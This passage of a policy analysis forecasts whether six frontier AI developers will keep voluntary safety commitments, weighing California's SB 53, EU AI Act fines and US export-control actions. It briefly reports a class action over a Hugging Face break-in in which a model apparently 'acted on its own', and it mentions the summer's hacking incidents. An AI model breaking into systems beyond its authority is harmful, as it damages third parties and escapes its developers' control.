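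Professional auditors have a narrower complaint. Avani Desai, who runs the audit company Schellman, asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers would gain from stricter audit rules, but their worry is sound. If each company picks and pays its own auditor and no standard defines an audit, a lenient auditor has an advantage. The chemical industry's compulsory audits had agreed procedures, but researchers found no discernible effect on emissions.

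Supporters of the Accord, including Amodei and Zuckerberg, call it a start. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and argued that existing security laws would punish a company for neglect. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The engineering professor Shri Narayanan told the Associated Press that the Accord balances room for innovation with regulation (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

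The Associated Press also noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. This makes the Accord shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues used.

### What now stands behind the promises

When the companies signed the Seoul commitments, breaking them would have led to little more than embarrassment. Three kinds of legal pressure have appeared since then, and they differ greatly in size.

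California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. Lawsuits may hurt developers more than fines. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't use the model having acted on its own as a defence.

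The EU can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026. For the same company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents and test models itself.

The earlier, deliberately high estimate put the yearly cost of testing and legal work at $600 million. Under the compliance condition, the largest EU fine would outweigh that cost if the chance of getting caught were above 40%, and a much smaller chance would be enough at a realistic testing cost. The same fine can't outweigh the $6 billion a year in revenue lost to a six-week delay, even if detection is certain. European law can therefore plausibly make testing worthwhile for a company that would otherwise skimp on it, but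 it can't make a long delay worthwhile.

The third kind of pressure is improvised action by the US government. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, but gave it no authority to block a launch. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used its separate export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it let return on 1 July. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

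Losing a flagship model for nineteen days is a much heavier penalty than a California fine. But the government was reacting to what the models could do, not to a broken promise, and companies can't easily tell what would make it act again. The administration settled a voluntary review framework with the leading companies in August and kept it private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A coalition of groups has asked for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An unpublished rule can make companies more cautious in general, but it can't do much to make them keep any particular promise.

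The threat of new law has also changed. Trump promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle" the technology, and the task force discussed no new rules at its first formal meeting in October, although its leaders had warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But more than 20 countries called in September for mandatory testing, and the sponsors of three state laws described the summer's hacking incidents as a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Democrats will lead the next Congress, and the Accord allows that its steps might later become law.

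This is close to the situation in which the theory predicts the most voluntary effort, when legislators are interested but undecided. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last deadline, so a company that misses a deadline would be missing it just as the government decides what to recommend.

### New scores

Of the five features, only observability clearly changes. EU regulators can now demand evidence that a company would prefer not to give, and employees in California have some protection if they speak up, so raising the observability score by one point for each kind of promise seems fair. The Accord's auditors don't raise it further, because they see only what the company agrees to show them. Producers, substitutes, pace and cost stay the same, since a fine for breaking a promise doesn't reduce the cost of keeping it.

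| Calculation | Publish and assess: old, new | Withhold or halt: old, new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observability score | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Implied rate (weighted average) | 73%, 73% | 71%, 71% |
| Trend line | 80%, 86% | 39%, 44% |

The implied rates don't change. For withholding, this is because all ten past regimes score at least 1 on observability, so raising AI's score from 0 to 1 brings it closer to each of them by the same amount. Every weight rises by 0.05, which barely changes the average. Adding a point for cost as well, as a crude way of counting penalties, raises the implied rate only to 72% and the trend line to 50%.

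This is a flaw in the method, not evidence that law is useless, because the features describe an industry and leave out the penalties a government imposes. The RSPB's review of voluntary schemes is a better guide. Schemes backed by other policies or a credible threat of regulation did much better than the rest, which is a reason to put the forecasts for testing somewhat above what the Seoul commitments alone would suggest.

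### Forecasts for the five dated items

The ranges below are judgements made in early December 2026 and informed by the rates above. A promise counts as kept only if there is public evidence by 28 February 2027 that it was kept. The third column gives the chance that a typical signatory keeps the promise, and the last gives the chance that all six do.

| Item | What counts as kept | One company | All six |
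| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team, 31 December | The company or the White House confirms that the team exists | 92–98% | 70–90% |
| External auditor, 31 December | The company names the auditor, or the White House confirms that this company has hired one | 75–90% | 30–60% |
| Controls roadmap, 31 December | The company publishes steps with dates | 75–90% | 30–60% |
| Minimum standards, 31 January | The company publishes them, or an outsider who has read them confirms that they are in force | 40–65% | 5–25% |
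| Board review, 31 January | The company confirms that the committee met and discussed compliance | 65–85% | 20–45% |

All six companies published a framework after Seoul, and the forecast starts from that record, though the Wilson interval for six out of six has a lower bound of 61%. They are also richer and more closely watched than the average Seoul signatory, and the deadlines are only weeks away, which leaves little time for priorities to change.

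If each of the six companies independently had a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that all six would succeed would be 0.9^6, or 53%. But the companies negotiated the dates together, so they will probably succeed or fail together to some extent, and most of the ranges in the last column are higher than multiplication would give.

Companies will almost certainly meet the internal team commitment, because they can do it by giving new titles to people they already employ. Hiring an auditor takes longer, because they have to negotiate a contract over the holidays. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" would let a company count an outside tester it already uses, and most of these companies have one. The December statement mentions only an auditor, so a strict reader might not accept a tester. Writing a roadmap depends only on the company, but these companies have often produced vague documents,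 and a single paragraph without dates would fail the test above.

The minimum standards get the lowest figures because outsiders can't see them. If a bare statement that standards exist were enough, the chance for one company would be 85–95%. The difference between that range and 40–65% is a guess at how often companies will comply formally without giving evidence of anything more. Directors can meet for the board review at short notice, but the words "aim to" give a company an easy excuse for not holding it, and a company might hold the review without announcing it.

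A good result on these five would be weak evidence of how well companies will keep their next set of promises. Signatories of the hate speech code reviewed 90% of reported posts on time in its fourth year, but 64% two years later.

### A forecast for withholding

The Seoul promise to withhold a model has no deadline and may never apply, so the forecast has to be conditional. Suppose that before the end of 2027 a leading signatory's own assessment puts a model above the company's risk threshold, and its safeguards don't bring the risk back down. The signatory has promised not to develop or deploy such a model, and the chance that it would stop development is very different from the chance that it would hold back deployment.

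| Half of the promise | What counts as kept | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment | The company doesn't release the model until safeguards are adequate; release to a few vetted users counts if the framework treats that limit as a safeguard | 55–80% |
| Development | The company stops work on the model and on more capable successors until then | 10–30% |

Raising the threshold after the test result, or reclassifying the model, would break either half of the promise. A suspension ordered by the government wouldn't count as keeping it, since the company would have had no choice.

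For deployment, the top of the range is above the weighted average of 71% because companies can sell an older model or a version with safeguards instead. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model in 2026, and the US government has shown that it can pull a released model from the market within days. The case for a lower forecast is that outsiders learn of restraint far more often than they learn of a company deciding against it, and that the best free model is only about three months behind.

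The range for development is below even the trend line's 44%. Four of the six companies that wrote both halves into their frameworks have already loosened them, partly by making a pause depend on what rivals do. In infant formula, the closest past regime, no company fully complied with the code. Nearly all the legal pressure described above applies to selling a model or publishing a document, and outsiders have almost no way to tell whether training has stopped. The range is above zero because Anthropic delayed a training run for six weeks when no rule required it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

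Most forecasts about whether companies will keep these commitments will be impossible to score, since a company that quietly decided its safeguards were good enough would look the same as one that never had to decide whether to stop. A public announcement can be checked, and there is perhaps a 5–15% chance that at least one Seoul signatory will announce by the end of 2027 that it has stopped developing a model because the model crossed the company's own threshold. The chance is low mainly because a company that wants to stop can give a less embarrassing reason, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.
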